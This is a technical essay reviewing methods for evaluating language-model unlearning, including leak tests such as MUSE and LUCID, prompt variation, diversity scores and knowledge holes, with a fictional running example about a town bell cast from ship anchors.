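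The word-match criterion counts a model's answer as a leak if it contains every word of the reference answer. The entailment criterion counts it as a leak if another model judges that the two answers mean the same thing. The table gives the results for News. MUSE has 100 questions, so its counts are also percentages. LUCID's percentages are its counts divided by 69,609.

| Model | MUSE, word match | LUCID, word match | MUSE, entailment | LUCID, entailment |
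|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33 | 4,688 (6.7%) | 19 | 23,605 (33.9%) |
| Gradient ascent with KL regularization | 18 | 3,702 (5.3%) | 3 | 21,650 (31.1%) |
| NPO with KL regularization | 19 | 3,780 (5.4%) | 6 | 21,571 (31.0%) |
| NPO with training on retained text | 27 | 4,454 (6.4%) | 13 | 23,474 (33.7%) |
| Task vectors | 33 | 4,853 (7.0%) | 10 | 23,808 (34.2%) |

Jiang and colleagues compare the 23,605 with the 19 in the first row and call it a "1,242-fold improvement" in identifying retained knowledge. However, LUCID used 696 times as many questions as MUSE, and its rate of 33.9% is only 1.8 times MUSE's 19%. By word match, they report a 142-fold increase, but LUCID's rate is about a fifth of MUSE's. MUSE's reference answers are the shortest possible phrases from the text, which probably makes it easier for an answer to contain every word. The first row also describes the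 model before unlearning, which should be able to answer questions about the news articles, so its correct answers aren't failures that MUSE overlooked.

The second row shows that after gradient ascent with KL regularization, leaks by the entailment criterion fall by 84% on MUSE, from 19 to 3, but by only 8% on LUCID, from 23,605 to 21,650. The method would therefore appear to remove most of the knowledge if tested only on MUSE, but almost none if tested only on LUCID.

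MUSE and LUCID must contain different kinds of question, so MUSE's low coverage can't be the whole explanation for its few leaks. If MUSE's 100 questions were a random draw from the same pool as LUCID's, they would have produced about 31 leaks, and the chance of getting 3 or fewer would be negligible.

One likely difference is how easily a model can answer without having read the articles. Lee and colleagues told GPT-4 that questions should not be answerable from common knowledge alone. The instructions for HANKER, which Jiang and colleagues print in full, require only that questions be "answerable solely from the given context" and have a unique answer. Their worked example uses a passage about Lent and asks which denomination observes it from Clean Monday. A model could easily know the reference answer, "Greek Orthodox", without the passage. If many of the 69,609 questions are like this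 one, unlearning the news articles shouldn't stop the model from answering them.

A retrained model would show how many there are, because it would answer these questions too. Lee and colleagues had made one for MUSE, but Jiang and colleagues don't include it in their tables. Without it, the LUCID results are hard to interpret. On MUSE's own overlap score, the model scored 63.9 before unlearning and 50.2 after gradient ascent with KL regularization, while the retrained model scored 33.1. The method therefore removed 13.7 of the 30.8 points it should have removed, or 44%. Nobody has reported the retrained model's score on LUCID, so the same calculation isn't possible there. The fall from 33.9% to 31.1% would be nearly half of the possible improvement if the retrained model answered 28% of LUCID's questions correctly, but only about an eighth if it answered 10%.

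The Books results have a similar pattern. With the same unlearning method, entailment leaks fall from 15 to 7 on MUSE and from 34.3% to 28.9% on LUCID. But one Books result casts doubt on the entailment criterion. After NPO with training on retained text, word matches on MUSE's questions fall from 25 to 0, while entailment leaks rise from 15 to 34. Lee and colleagues measured an overlap score of 0.0 for the same kind of model. Answers that share no words with the correct ones are unlikely to reveal more than before, so the judge was probably counting some broken answers as leaks.

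It is also unclear from LUCID's counts how many facts leaked. Each fact has about four questions, so the 21,650 leaks could come from roughly a third of the 16,912 facts or from all of them. For someone worried about particular facts, the share of facts with at least one leak would be more useful, and it should be easy to calculate from LUCID's records.

### Facts in both the forget set and the retain set

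Deleting shared facts removed 31.7% of the News list and 33.7% of the Books list. To measure how this affected the results, Jiang and colleagues also tested the News models on a set of questions that included the shared facts. The deletion reduced the leak count by 71% to 73% under word match and by 58% to 59% under entailment.

Part of this reduction came from cutting the test from 126,224 questions to 69,609. The counts would have fallen by about 45% for that reason alone, even if shared facts leaked no more often than others. But the rates also fell. For gradient ascent with KL regularization, the entailment rate dropped from 41.4% to 31.1% and the word-match rate from 10.5% to 5.3%. If the smaller set is the larger one without the questions on shared facts, the model gave the reference answer to 54% of the deleted questions and 31% of the others. This is expected, since the method trains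 the model to preserve what it knew about the retained text.

The 7,851 deleted facts also had unusually many questions, 56,615 in total or about seven per fact, even though the generator writes at most five at a time. Presumably a common fact, such as which country a city is in, appears in many news passages and gets new questions from each. Keeping such facts would have weighted the test toward the knowledge that least needed testing.

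Jiang and colleagues report in their abstract that redundancy inflates ROUGE, the word-overlap score, "from 19.7% to 26.1%". These figures are the smallest and largest relative increases among the four unlearning methods, not the scores without and with the shared facts, as the wording suggests. For task vectors, the average score rose from about 0.22 without shared facts to 0.28 with them, an increase of 26.1%. For the other three methods, the increase was about 20%. The 32.4% to 35.2% they give for entailment scores is also a range of relative increases.

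The paper is also inconsistent about which way ignoring the overlap biases the test. The introduction says that it penalises models for knowledge they may legitimately keep, but the results section says that traditional evaluations "may significantly overestimate unlearning effectiveness" for the same reason. The introduction is right, because a higher score here means that the model remembers more, so counting shared facts as leaks makes unlearning look less effective than it is. The abstract of the 2025 version correctly refers to inflated measurements of memorisation.

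Shared facts can inflate a method's score. Suppose two methods remove the story of the anchors equally well, but one also removes the name of the town's founder, which the developer wanted to keep. On a test that counts the founder's name as a leak, the more destructive method gets the better score. An evaluator could catch this by putting the shared facts in a separate set of retain questions, where a failure to answer would be a sign of damage. Jiang and colleagues leave testing retained knowledge with LUCID to future work.

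They also argue that much of MUSE tests knowledge the model is supposed to retain. After they deleted facts shared by the forget and retain sets, the number of facts that MUSE's questions covered fell from 193 to 102 on News and from 2,922 to 473 on Books. Some overlap in Books is deliberate, because Lee and colleagues used the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan wiki about them as the retain set. The 84% drop on Books doesn't measure the share of misdirected questions, because the coverage formula credits any fact linking two matching characters, and the facts linking major characters are the ones a fan wiki is most likely to repeat.

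Lee and colleagues' results for the retrained model make it doubtful that the wiki contains the answers to most of the Books questions about the novels. That model, which had trained on the wiki but not on the novels, scored 74.5 on questions about the wiki and only 28.9 on questions about the novels. Differences in wording between the two sources might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

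For hazardous knowledge, it is less clear how to treat facts that appear in both the forget and retain sets. In TOFU and MUSE, the retain set defines what the model may know. WMDP's retain set is general Wikipedia text, and nobody has approved every sentence in it as safe. If a hazardous detail appeared in both that text and the biology papers, LUCID would delete it from the test.

Some questions don't belong clearly to either side. In *BLUR*, a benchmark for this kind of overlap, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is both a medicine and a potential weapon. They say it is unclear what a good unlearned model should answer, and a program that compares triples can't settle that. For a hazard test, it would be safer to have an expert review the facts marked for deletion, or at least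 those on the most sensitive subjects.

### Errors and gaps in the list

To check LUCID's output, Jiang and colleagues read 100 passages from each part of MUSE and found that 76% of the News triples and 61% of the Books triples accurately represented the text. If those rates hold for the final lists, about 4,000 of the 16,912 News facts and 10,600 of the 27,254 Books facts are inaccurate.

The damage to the questions is smaller because the generator also receives the original passage and can often write a sensible question despite a bad triple. The researchers rated 91% of the News questions and 84% of the Books questions as relevant, and rated the same percentages of reference answers as agreeing with the passages. But a wrong reference answer can make the test miss a leak. For example, if the reference answer is that Tamm made the bell from church silver, a model that correctly answers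 "ship anchors" will pass.

These checks start from the triples LUCID extracted, so they don't show how many facts it missed. This is the more serious gap for coverage, because if the triples contain 60% of the facts in a text, a test that covers every triple still covers at most 60% of those facts.

Indirect evidence suggests that the missing share could be large. In *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023) examined the REBEL extractor's dataset, which pairs texts with triples. They had people write down the triples that 50 of the texts expressed. More than 70% of that information was missing from the dataset's triples, and about 45% of the dataset's triples weren't in the texts. An extractor trained on such examples may learn to leave things out. But the sample was small, and the percentages describe flaws in the dataset, so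 they aren't error rates for LUCID on news or novels.

Other extractors also miss many facts. In *KGGen*, Mo, Yu and colleagues (2025) built an extractor around GPT-4o and tested it on 100 articles of about 1,000 words. They took 15 facts from each article and had a language model judge whether each fact could be inferred from the extracted triples. Their tool captured 66% of the facts, compared with 48% for Microsoft's GraphRAG and 30% for an older program, OpenIE. They didn't test REBEL. Although they designed both the winning tool and the benchmark, their tool still missed about a third of the facts, on short articles written by a language model.

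Exact matching causes a different kind of error. LUCID deletes a fact only if the entities and the relation are the same in both collections. It would treat (Korvath, founded by, Ilse Tamm) and (I. Tamm, founder of, Korvath) as different facts, leave the first on the test list, and count the founder's name as a leak. The collections therefore probably share more facts than LUCID found. LUCID can also delete a fact that the collections don't share. Two identical triples saying that Tamm was mayor might refer to different terms in office, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that facts that look identical may differ in meaning depending on their context. In the 2025 version, they said the matching covered triples that "share equivalent structures" as well as exact matches, but they later dropped this wording.

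Mo and colleagues' tool reduces the first error by having a language model group different forms of the same entity, such as "New York City" and "NYC", before it builds the final graph. They report that the model sometimes groups different entities together or leaves forms of the same entity separate.

*Confess What You Know* (2026) compares whole statements by meaning. It measures how well several automatically built forget sets recover the known facts about 20 TOFU authors. For each fact, it uses embeddings to find the three most similar candidates about the same author, then GPT-4o to check whether any of them makes the same claim. It reports recall, the share of known facts that a set recovers, and precision, the share of the set's contents that match a known fact. Recall is somewhat conservative because one candidate has to contain the whole fact.

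The same procedure would be a good test of LUCID. The writers in TOFU are invented, so the 400 question-and-answer pairs about those 20 people are a complete record of what the model was taught about them. Running LUCID on that material would show how many of the facts it lists. There is no complete record for biosecurity, but an evaluator could have an expert list the facts in a few dozen passages and check how many of those facts LUCID finds.

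Another problem is that LUCID deletes single triples, but its generator writes questions from whole passages, so a question can test a fact that LUCID has deleted. In the Lent example, the triple records only that Lent belongs to the Greek Orthodox religion, yet the second sample question is about how long Lent lasts. A question written for the fact about Korvath's anchors could likewise be about who founded the town, even after LUCID has deleted the fact about the founder. Checking the finished questions, as well as the triples, against the retain set would help.

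### Importance and order

Coverage treats every fact as equally important. That is reasonable for Harry Potter, but a text on a hazardous subject mixes trivia with a few details that matter a great deal. The evaluator can give each fact a weight and calculate:

weighted coverage = total weight of the covered facts ÷ total weight of all facts

Suppose her prompts cover eight of ten facts about Korvath, a plain coverage of 80%. If the eight have a weight of 1 each and the two she missed have a weight of 6 each, her weighted coverage is 8 ÷ 20 = 40%. She can weight leaks in the same way. The weights are a matter of judgment, and experts may disagree about them, so it is sensible to publish the plain figure too. (Categories of harm that a test hardly ever reaches are a related problem, which weighting can't solve without prompts that reach them.)

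Weighting every fact equally can still give some subjects more weight than others. When Hu and colleagues reused the questions in RWKU, the benchmark about forgetting celebrities, they removed the many duplicates and rewordings and kept at most ten questions per person, so that nobody could dominate the result. LUCID has no such limit, so a character who appears in a thousand triples gets about four thousand questions.

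Some knowledge doesn't fit into triples. To cast a bell, a founder has to dry the clay mould thoroughly before pouring the metal, because steam from damp clay can burst the mould. An extractor might produce (mould, made from, clay) and (bell, made from, metal). Both are true, but they leave out the order of the steps, the reason for it and the sign that the mould is ready. *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Construction Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes REBEL as covering more than 200 types of relation, but the relations in its dataset are of the kind found in an encyclopedia's fact boxes. Josifoski and colleagues found that half of them occurred no more than 34 times, while the most common occurred 716,679 times.

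This weakness matters particularly for hazard tests, since someone making something dangerous needs a working procedure more than a set of separate facts. A model could fail every question about the individual materials and still describe the right sequence, or answer them all correctly and be unable to explain how to combine the materials. Questions that chain several facts together can test some of this procedural knowledge, but only if the list includes the connections between facts. For a procedure, it would make more sense for an expert to list the steps, the conditions for each one and the usual mistakes. The evaluator of the Korvath model could then ask why a founder waits before pouring the metal, a question that a generator working from LUCID's triples would be unlikely to write.

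## Varying the wording, form and reasoning of the prompts

A complete list of facts tells the evaluator what to ask about but not how to ask it. If she writes one question per fact, a model may fail that question and still answer another about the same thing. She could ask about Korvath's anchors in at least six ways:

| Variation | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What did Ilse Tamm melt down to make the bell of Korvath? | Ship anchors |
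| Paraphrase | Which objects supplied the metal for the bell that Ilse Tamm cast in Korvath? | Ship anchors |
| Completion | Ilse Tamm cast the bell of Korvath from melted ____ | Ship anchors |
| Inverse question | Which town has a bell made from ship anchors? | Korvath |
| Chain of two facts | What is the bell made from in the town that Ilse Tamm founded? | Ship anchors |
| Chain of three facts | What was the original purpose of the metal in the bell of the town that Ilse Tamm founded? | Holding ships in place |

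The inverse question states half of the fact, so a correct answer helps only someone who already knows about the anchors. But the answer also shows that the model still connects the anchors with Korvath.

### Forgetting that depends on the form of the question

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) measured how well forgetting carries over from one form to another. The models were meant to forget what they had learned about 200 famous people in their original training. Two of the four unlearning methods, rejection tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), trained on questions and answers. Rejection tuning teaches the model to reply "I don't know", and DPO teaches it to prefer a refusal to its original answer. The other two, gradient ascent and NPO, trained on ordinary passages about each person.

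The test used plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, and questions the model had to answer one character at a time. In the last two forms, a model can answer correctly without producing the tokens that unlearning suppressed. For example, it would normally give Stephen King's year of birth as "1947", but in a multiple-choice question it only has to output "A". The multiple-choice questions tested the same knowledge as the fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the character-by-character questions the same knowledge as the plain questions.

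Ye and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer to each question. The table shows how much that probability fell for Llama 3 8B, with the fall on retain-set questions in parentheses.

| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Character by character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% (8%) | 49% (21%) | 20% (8%) | 15% (4%) |
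| NPO | 47% (6%) | 53% (21%) | 20% (7%) | 17% (5%) |
| Rejection tuning | 58% (48%) | 34% (29%) | 6% (5%) | 19% (14%) |
| DPO | 49% (33%) | 27% (20%) | 4% (1%) | 12% (6%) |

Rejection tuning looks like the best method on plain questions but has almost no effect on multiple-choice ones. The effects of gradient ascent and NPO transfer well from passages to plain questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts, but much less well to the two forms that need different tokens.

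The multiple-choice figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. If each question had four options, a model that had forgotten everything would still give the right letter a probability of about 25%. The original model gave it 71.5%, so complete forgetting would reduce that probability by about 65%. Gradient ascent achieved 31% of that reduction and rejection tuning 9%, both still less than on plain questions and blanks.

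The figures in parentheses show that rejection tuning did nearly as much damage to what the model knew about other people. The model had apparently learned to refuse plain questions in general. A multiple-choice test of retained knowledge would have missed this. Ye and colleagues found that rejection tuning and DPO had little effect on two general multiple-choice benchmarks, but significantly lowered scores on one with free-form answers.

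The retain-set questions should therefore come in the same forms as the forget-set questions. On Mistral 7B, NPO cut the probability of correct character-by-character answers by 80% on the forget set and 72% on the retain set, so the model had mostly lost the ability to answer in that form. The forget-set result alone would have looked like excellent forgetting.

Ye and colleagues also propose a method meant to work for every form. It changes the weights so that the model's internal representation of one person, such as Stephen King, leads to that of another, such as Donald Trump. On Llama, it reduced the probability more than the other four methods did in every form, but the reduction was 71% on plain questions and only 25% on multiple choice.

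### Inverse questions and chains

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) builds a benchmark from facts stored as triples, as LUCID does, but takes them from public databases. The main results use Wikidata, the fact database related to Wikipedia. For each target fact, DeepSeek-V3 wrote one direct question, two paraphrases, one inverse question, two questions that chain two facts and one that chains three, all in both question and fill-in-the-blank form. After filtering, 1,614 prompts about target knowledge remained. The unlearning methods trained only on the direct questions, so the other prompts measure how far forgetting extends beyond the questions used in training.

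The score is 1 minus the average share of the reference answer that appears in the model's reply. It should be close to 0 before unlearning and close to 1 afterwards. These are some of the results for prompts in question form:

| Question type | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after NPO | Mistral before | Mistral after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.074 | 0.635 | 0.253 | 0.985 |
| Paraphrase | 0.106 | 0.595 | 0.257 | 0.971 |
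| Inverse | 0.096 | 0.209 | 0.364 | 0.322 |
| Chain | 0.112 | 0.406 | 0.582 | 0.778 |

On Llama, NPO achieved 61% of the possible increase on direct questions, 55% on paraphrases, 33% on chains and 13% on inverse questions. On Mistral, gradient ascent removed nearly all the direct answers, but the inverse answers became slightly more accurate. Unlearning probably affects inverse questions less because they have different answers. Training a model not to say "ship anchors" when asked about the bell doesn't directly make it less likely to say "Korvath" when asked about the anchors.

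Paraphrases are the easiest variation to generate, but in both models they gave almost the same result as the direct questions. The evaluator would have learned more from one inverse question than from a dozen paraphrases.

On chains, Mistral scored 0.582 before any unlearning, so it was already missing more than half of the reference answers. This is hard to reconcile with Dahal and colleagues' statement that they kept only questions the original models could answer. The unlearning method they propose also has inconsistent results. On Llama's direct questions, it scores a perfect 1.000 in the main results but 0.062 in a later robustness test, under the condition that should have changed nothing. GONE's design is therefore more useful than its ranking of methods.

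Chains are also harder to interpret than single questions. One of GONE's patterns goes from a film to its director and then to the director's country. Suppose the model was meant to unlearn the director's name. It might still answer correctly by guessing the country from the film's language, or answer wrongly despite retaining the name because it hasn't learned where the director comes from. To avoid the first problem, evaluators need chains whose final answer is hard to guess without the target fact. They can deal with the second by asking about each link separately.

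### Other ways of combining facts

A chain is only one way to reach a fact indirectly. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six:

- **Chain.** The answer to one question is the subject of the next.
- **Rule.** The model applies a general rule to one case, as in "What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker?"
- **Alias.** The prompt uses another name for the same person or thing.
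- **Shared property.** The model has to find what two things have in common, such as that Hedwig and Pigwidgeon are both owls.
- **Elimination.** The prompt rules out some possibilities and asks for the one that remains.
- **Backward reasoning.** The prompt says that an expected consequence didn't happen, and the model has to work out what must therefore be false.

A program first matched facts that fitted one of these patterns. GPT-4o then wrote a question that left out the connecting fact. For example, it asked on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. A second model split each question into its parts to check that no step was missing, and another checked that the question had only one answer. This produced 500 questions of each type from an existing collection of Wikidata facts.

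Their measure, forget quality, is the percentage by which unlearning reduced a model's accuracy. A negative figure means that accuracy rose. Three of the six methods gave these results on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Single fact | Chain | Rule | Alias | Shared property | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
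| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

Indirect questions sometimes reveal less than single-fact questions. In 108 comparisons between the two across all three models and six methods, forget quality was lower on the indirect type in 62, higher in 45 and equal in one. Backward questions made forgetting look better than single-fact questions did for gradient ascent, but much worse for NPO. An evaluator who doesn't know which method the developer used can't pick the most revealing type in advance, so she should include several.

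Some of the variation may come from the questions, though. In one published example of backward reasoning, the model is told that any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that "Entity X" won't, and must say what follows. A reader who has never heard of Harry Potter can work out that Entity X isn't Dumbledore's student. If many backward questions are like this, a model could answer them correctly by logic alone after forgetting everything about the books. People who checked a sample gave it very high marks, but they were checking whether each question broke down into the intended steps. A better check would be to give the questions to a model without the target knowledge and discard those it answers correctly.

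### Facts that allow someone to infer the target

In GONE and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, the unlearned model has to combine the facts itself. A person could also ask it simple questions and combine the answers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured this risk in two models, using 200 target facts for each from a public database of more than a million.

They looked for supporting facts up to three steps from each target. For each candidate, the model chose between "yes", "no" and "unknown". They measured its confidence by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it is evenly divided between two options. They kept a fact if the model chose "yes" with an entropy of 1 or less.

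Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the surviving facts implied the target, under instructions to use no other knowledge. The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in this rating after unlearning, so a score of 1 would mean that the surviving facts no longer implied any of the targets.

One target fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's entropy on this fact from 0.252 to 1.127, so the model was no longer confident of it. But it still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the target fact from those two.

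In most settings, taking supporting facts into account lowered the effectiveness score by at least 20%, and in more than half by over 30%. These percentages can mislead when the initial score is low. For one version of NPO on Llama, the score fell by 94%, from 0.181 to 0.010, but the unlearning had hardly worked even before the drop. When NPO trained on questions instead of sentences, the score fell by only 15%, from 0.690 to 0.585. The absolute drops, 0.171 and 0.105, are much closer.

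It is also unclear how sound the inferences are. A firm can be known for its work for a property company without having designed every building the company owns. Wei and colleagues compared the judge with three PhD students on 50 targets and found that their ratings agreed closely. But every target was true, so the students and the judge might both have inferred them too readily. A useful control would include false targets, such as a building owned by the same company but designed by someone else.

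It is also debatable whether these inferences count as failures of unlearning. Suppose the retain set says that Korvath's fleet lost its anchors in the same winter that the town got its bell. The retrained model would learn this too, and a reader could guess the rest, so by that standard the unlearning did not fail. But if the target knowledge is hazardous, the person asking can use the fact whether the model states it or only makes it easy to work out. In that case, the forget set was too narrow, and the evaluator should report the inference separately from direct leaks.

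### What diversity scores measure

An evaluator who generates thousands of prompts needs a way to check their variety without reading them all. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of harmful comments they had generated to test content filters. Their measures included Self-BLEU for repeated wording, the average distance between embeddings for differences in meaning, and entropy for the mix of harm types.

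**Self-BLEU** calculates the share of each prompt's word sequences, usually one to four words long, that also appear in other prompts in the set. It combines the shares for each length into one score per prompt, then averages these scores. A generator can lower the average by swapping in synonyms, but this produces the kind of paraphrases that added so little in GONE. Larger sets tend to score higher because each prompt has more chances to match another, so scores are best compared between sets of the same size.

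**Mean embedding distance** is less sensitive to wording. It is the average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of prompts, where eᵢ and eⱼ are their embeddings. It doesn't measure how many different prompts a set contains. A set with 50 copies each of two questions whose similarity is 0 has a mean distance of about 0.505. So does a set of 100 different questions in which every pair has a similarity of 0.495.

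The **Vendi score** separates these two cases. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n prompts, in which each prompt has a similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing K by n gives the normalized similarity matrix, whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue is the share of the set that belongs to one independent kind of prompt. The score is:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

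It can be read as the effective number of different prompts. Suppose the evaluator has four prompts. Two are identical questions about what Tamm melted down, and two are identical questions about when she cast the bell. If the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, the normalized matrix is:

| | What (1) | What (2) | When (1) | When (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What (1)** | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
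| **What (2)** | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| **When (1)** | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| **When (2)** | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |

Each two-by-two block has the eigenvalues ½ and 0, so the whole matrix has ½, ½, 0 and 0. The zeros contribute nothing, which leaves −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2. The score is exp(ln 2) = 2, so the four prompts count as two. In practice, two questions about the same bell would have some similarity. If that similarity were 0.6, the eigenvalues would be 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the score would fall to about 1.65.

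Of the two sets of 100 prompts, the set of copies has a Vendi score of 2 and the set of different questions has a score of about 20. But the score depends on how the evaluator measures similarity. An embedding might place "What did Tamm make the bell from?" very close to its inverse because both mention the same things, even though unlearning can affect the two questions quite differently.

### High diversity with a subject missing

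All these scores compare the prompts with one another, so they can't be used to detect a subject that every prompt leaves out. Suppose the evaluator has one question each about Korvath's harbour, its market, its first mayor and the date of its bell, and every pair has a similarity of 0. The Vendi score is 4, the highest possible for four prompts, even though none of them is about the anchors. A set with three identical questions about the anchors and one about the date would test the fact that matters, but its score would be only 1.75.

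Entropy over a list of subjects comes closer to detecting the gap, since the list can include subjects that have no prompts. But a set that misses a subject can have the same entropy as one that covers them all. With five subjects, the entropy is 2 bits if four have a quarter of the prompts each and the fifth has none. It is also 2 bits if one subject has half of the prompts and the other four have an eighth each.

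Diversity therefore can't replace coverage. It would be better to make a grid with the facts down the side and the forms of question across the top, then count the prompts in each cell. Any empty row or column is a fact or form that nobody tested. This check matters even more if the evaluator rewards a generator for diverse prompts, since the generator could then score highly while leaving some facts untested.

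### Questions from someone who hasn't seen the templates

One weakness of the grid is that its columns contain only the forms the evaluator thought of. Researchers who propose an unlearning method often choose the forms too, and Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) checked how much that affected their results in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*.

The GraphSU method extends unlearning from the forget set to related training examples, which it finds through shared names, similar meaning and similar effects on the model. The baseline for comparison uses the same training objective on the forget set alone. The test prompts came from eight families of templates, including paraphrases, blanks, aliases and inverse questions. An answer counted as a leak if its embedding similarity to the target was at least 0.85. On TOFU, with the small model GPT-2 Medium, GraphSU reduced leaks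 from 93.25% to 46.83%.

Khan and colleagues then had another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, write 736 free-form questions, four for each of 184 target facts. They gave it the original question and answer but not the templates, the graph or any output from the unlearned models. They also added a combined detector, which counts a leak if any of several other checks finds one, such as a match with the target phrase or a judgment that the answer implies the target. For a harder test, they used 342 questions that the model had demonstrably answered before unlearning.

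| Questions | Leak detector | Baseline | GraphSU | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' templates | Original | 93.25% | 46.83% | 46.42 |
| 736 free-form questions | Original | 96.20% | 93.48% | 2.72 |
| 736 free-form questions | Combined | 75.68% | 62.09% | 13.59 |
| 342 confirmed questions | Combined | 79.82% | 65.50% | 14.33 |

With the original detector, GraphSU loses nearly all of its advantage on the free-form questions, but that detector flags almost every answer to them, so it can hardly show a difference. The combined detector is a fairer measure, and it shows that GraphSU still helps. GraphSU removes about 18% of the baseline's leaks by this measure, whereas the template results suggested that it removed half. Both the questions and the detector changed between these two results, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

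Khan and colleagues present this as evidence that GraphSU's benefit extends to unfamiliar questions, and the improvement is too large to be chance variation among the questions. They acknowledge that testing only on their own templates can overstate how well a method generalises. Under the same detector, GraphSU's leak rate was twice as high on questions from an outside source, which matters more to an evaluator than the improvement.

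The templates were also flawed because their inverse questions contain the target value, as in "Which author is affiliated with Northbridge University?", and the detector measures how closely the answer resembles the target. A model that merely repeated the question could therefore be counted as leaking. Blind questions can help expose this flaw. GraphSU's largest gain in this setting, 55 points, was on inverse questions, and part of it may have come from GraphSU making the model less likely to repeat the question.

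A blind generator still has limits. Qwen2.5-3B started from the same questions and answers as the templates, so its prompts couldn't reveal a fact missing from that set, and a small model may rarely produce unusual forms such as spelling out an answer. Using several generators and having at least one person write questions too would help. Khan and colleagues fixed the models and the detectors' thresholds before running the blind test. If they had used the free-form questions to choose between versions of GraphSU, they would have needed a new set to measure how well the chosen version worked.

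## Using the unlearned model's answers to choose the next prompts

Khan and colleagues hid the unlearned models' answers from the model that wrote the free-form questions. An evaluator can instead give the generator each answer before it writes the next prompt. If the Korvath model answers a question about harbours with gibberish, the generator writes more questions about harbours, and if the answer is good, it switches to another subject. This makes the prompt set adaptive, whereas a fixed set is complete before the unlearned model answers anything.

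Feedback-driven search has found knowledge that a model was meant to unlearn but that fixed prompts missed, as in *REBEL* (2026). Evaluators can also use it to look for harmless knowledge that the model lost by accident.

### Why a leak test needs a companion

A model that answers nothing passes any leak test, so a developer who cares only about leaks may damage a good model. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, checked one model at several points while it unlearned 50 harmful samples on subjects such as drugs and weapons. After 600 training steps, it still gave harmful answers to two of them (4%), and only 0.6% of its answers to harmless questions about neighbouring subjects got the lowest grade on a scale of 1 to 10. A leak test alone would favour the version after 740 steps, which gave no harmful answers but got the lowest grade on 38.5% of its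 answers to the harmless questions.

This happens because unlearning can make an answer less likely in many ways. A model can stop saying "Paris" because unlearning removed the fact that Paris is the capital of France, or because it damaged the general concept of a capital. In an example from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), unlearning the capital of France also unlearned the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly.

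Retain-set questions often miss such damage because they are too far from the forget set. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, wrote harmless questions that resemble the target knowledge in different ways. For the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, one of their targets, they asked about the shuttle's first flight (same subject), the depth of the Challenger Deep in the ocean (same word) and Usain Bolt's time in the 100 metres (same form of question). The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.2 3B after it unlearned the disaster using training data from an earlier benchmark.

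| Model | General knowledge | Same form | Same word | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained text | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 |
| NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 |
| RMU | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 |

RMU lowered the model's general knowledge score by only two points, but the model could no longer answer any of the questions about the Challenger shuttle itself. When Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the RMU model just repeated the word "Answer".

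The damage also extends beyond the neighbouring subjects. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.1 8B with forget sets drawn from Wikipedia. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3 points for forget-set passages, 3.6 points for other passages on the same subject and 2.9 points for passages on different subjects. An evaluator can write questions by hand about one neighbouring subject, but not about every other subject the model can answer questions about.

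### The four properties of a knowledge hole

Ko and colleagues call these accidental losses knowledge holes. A prompt reveals one if it has four properties:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set doesn't contain the information needed to answer it.

The prompt "How does an anchor hold a ship in place?" would reveal a knowledge hole if the original Korvath model explained it properly and the unlearned model produced gibberish. Gibberish in response to "What did Ilse Tamm melt down to make the bell?" wouldn't count as a knowledge hole, because the developer wanted the model to forget the answer.

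The fourth property depends on the wording of the forget set, which may not match what the developer wanted to remove. If the Korvath entry explains how anchors work, the anchor question no longer qualifies, even though the developer didn't mean the model to forget the answer.

### Prompts built from keywords

Ko and colleagues first searched close to the forget set. For three unlearning methods, a language model picked four keywords from each of the 50 harmful samples and wrote a harmless question about each keyword, which made 200 prompts. One example asks what a pipe is and how plumbers use it. For RMU, the forget set was 200 biology texts from WMDP, and five questions per text made 1,000 prompts.

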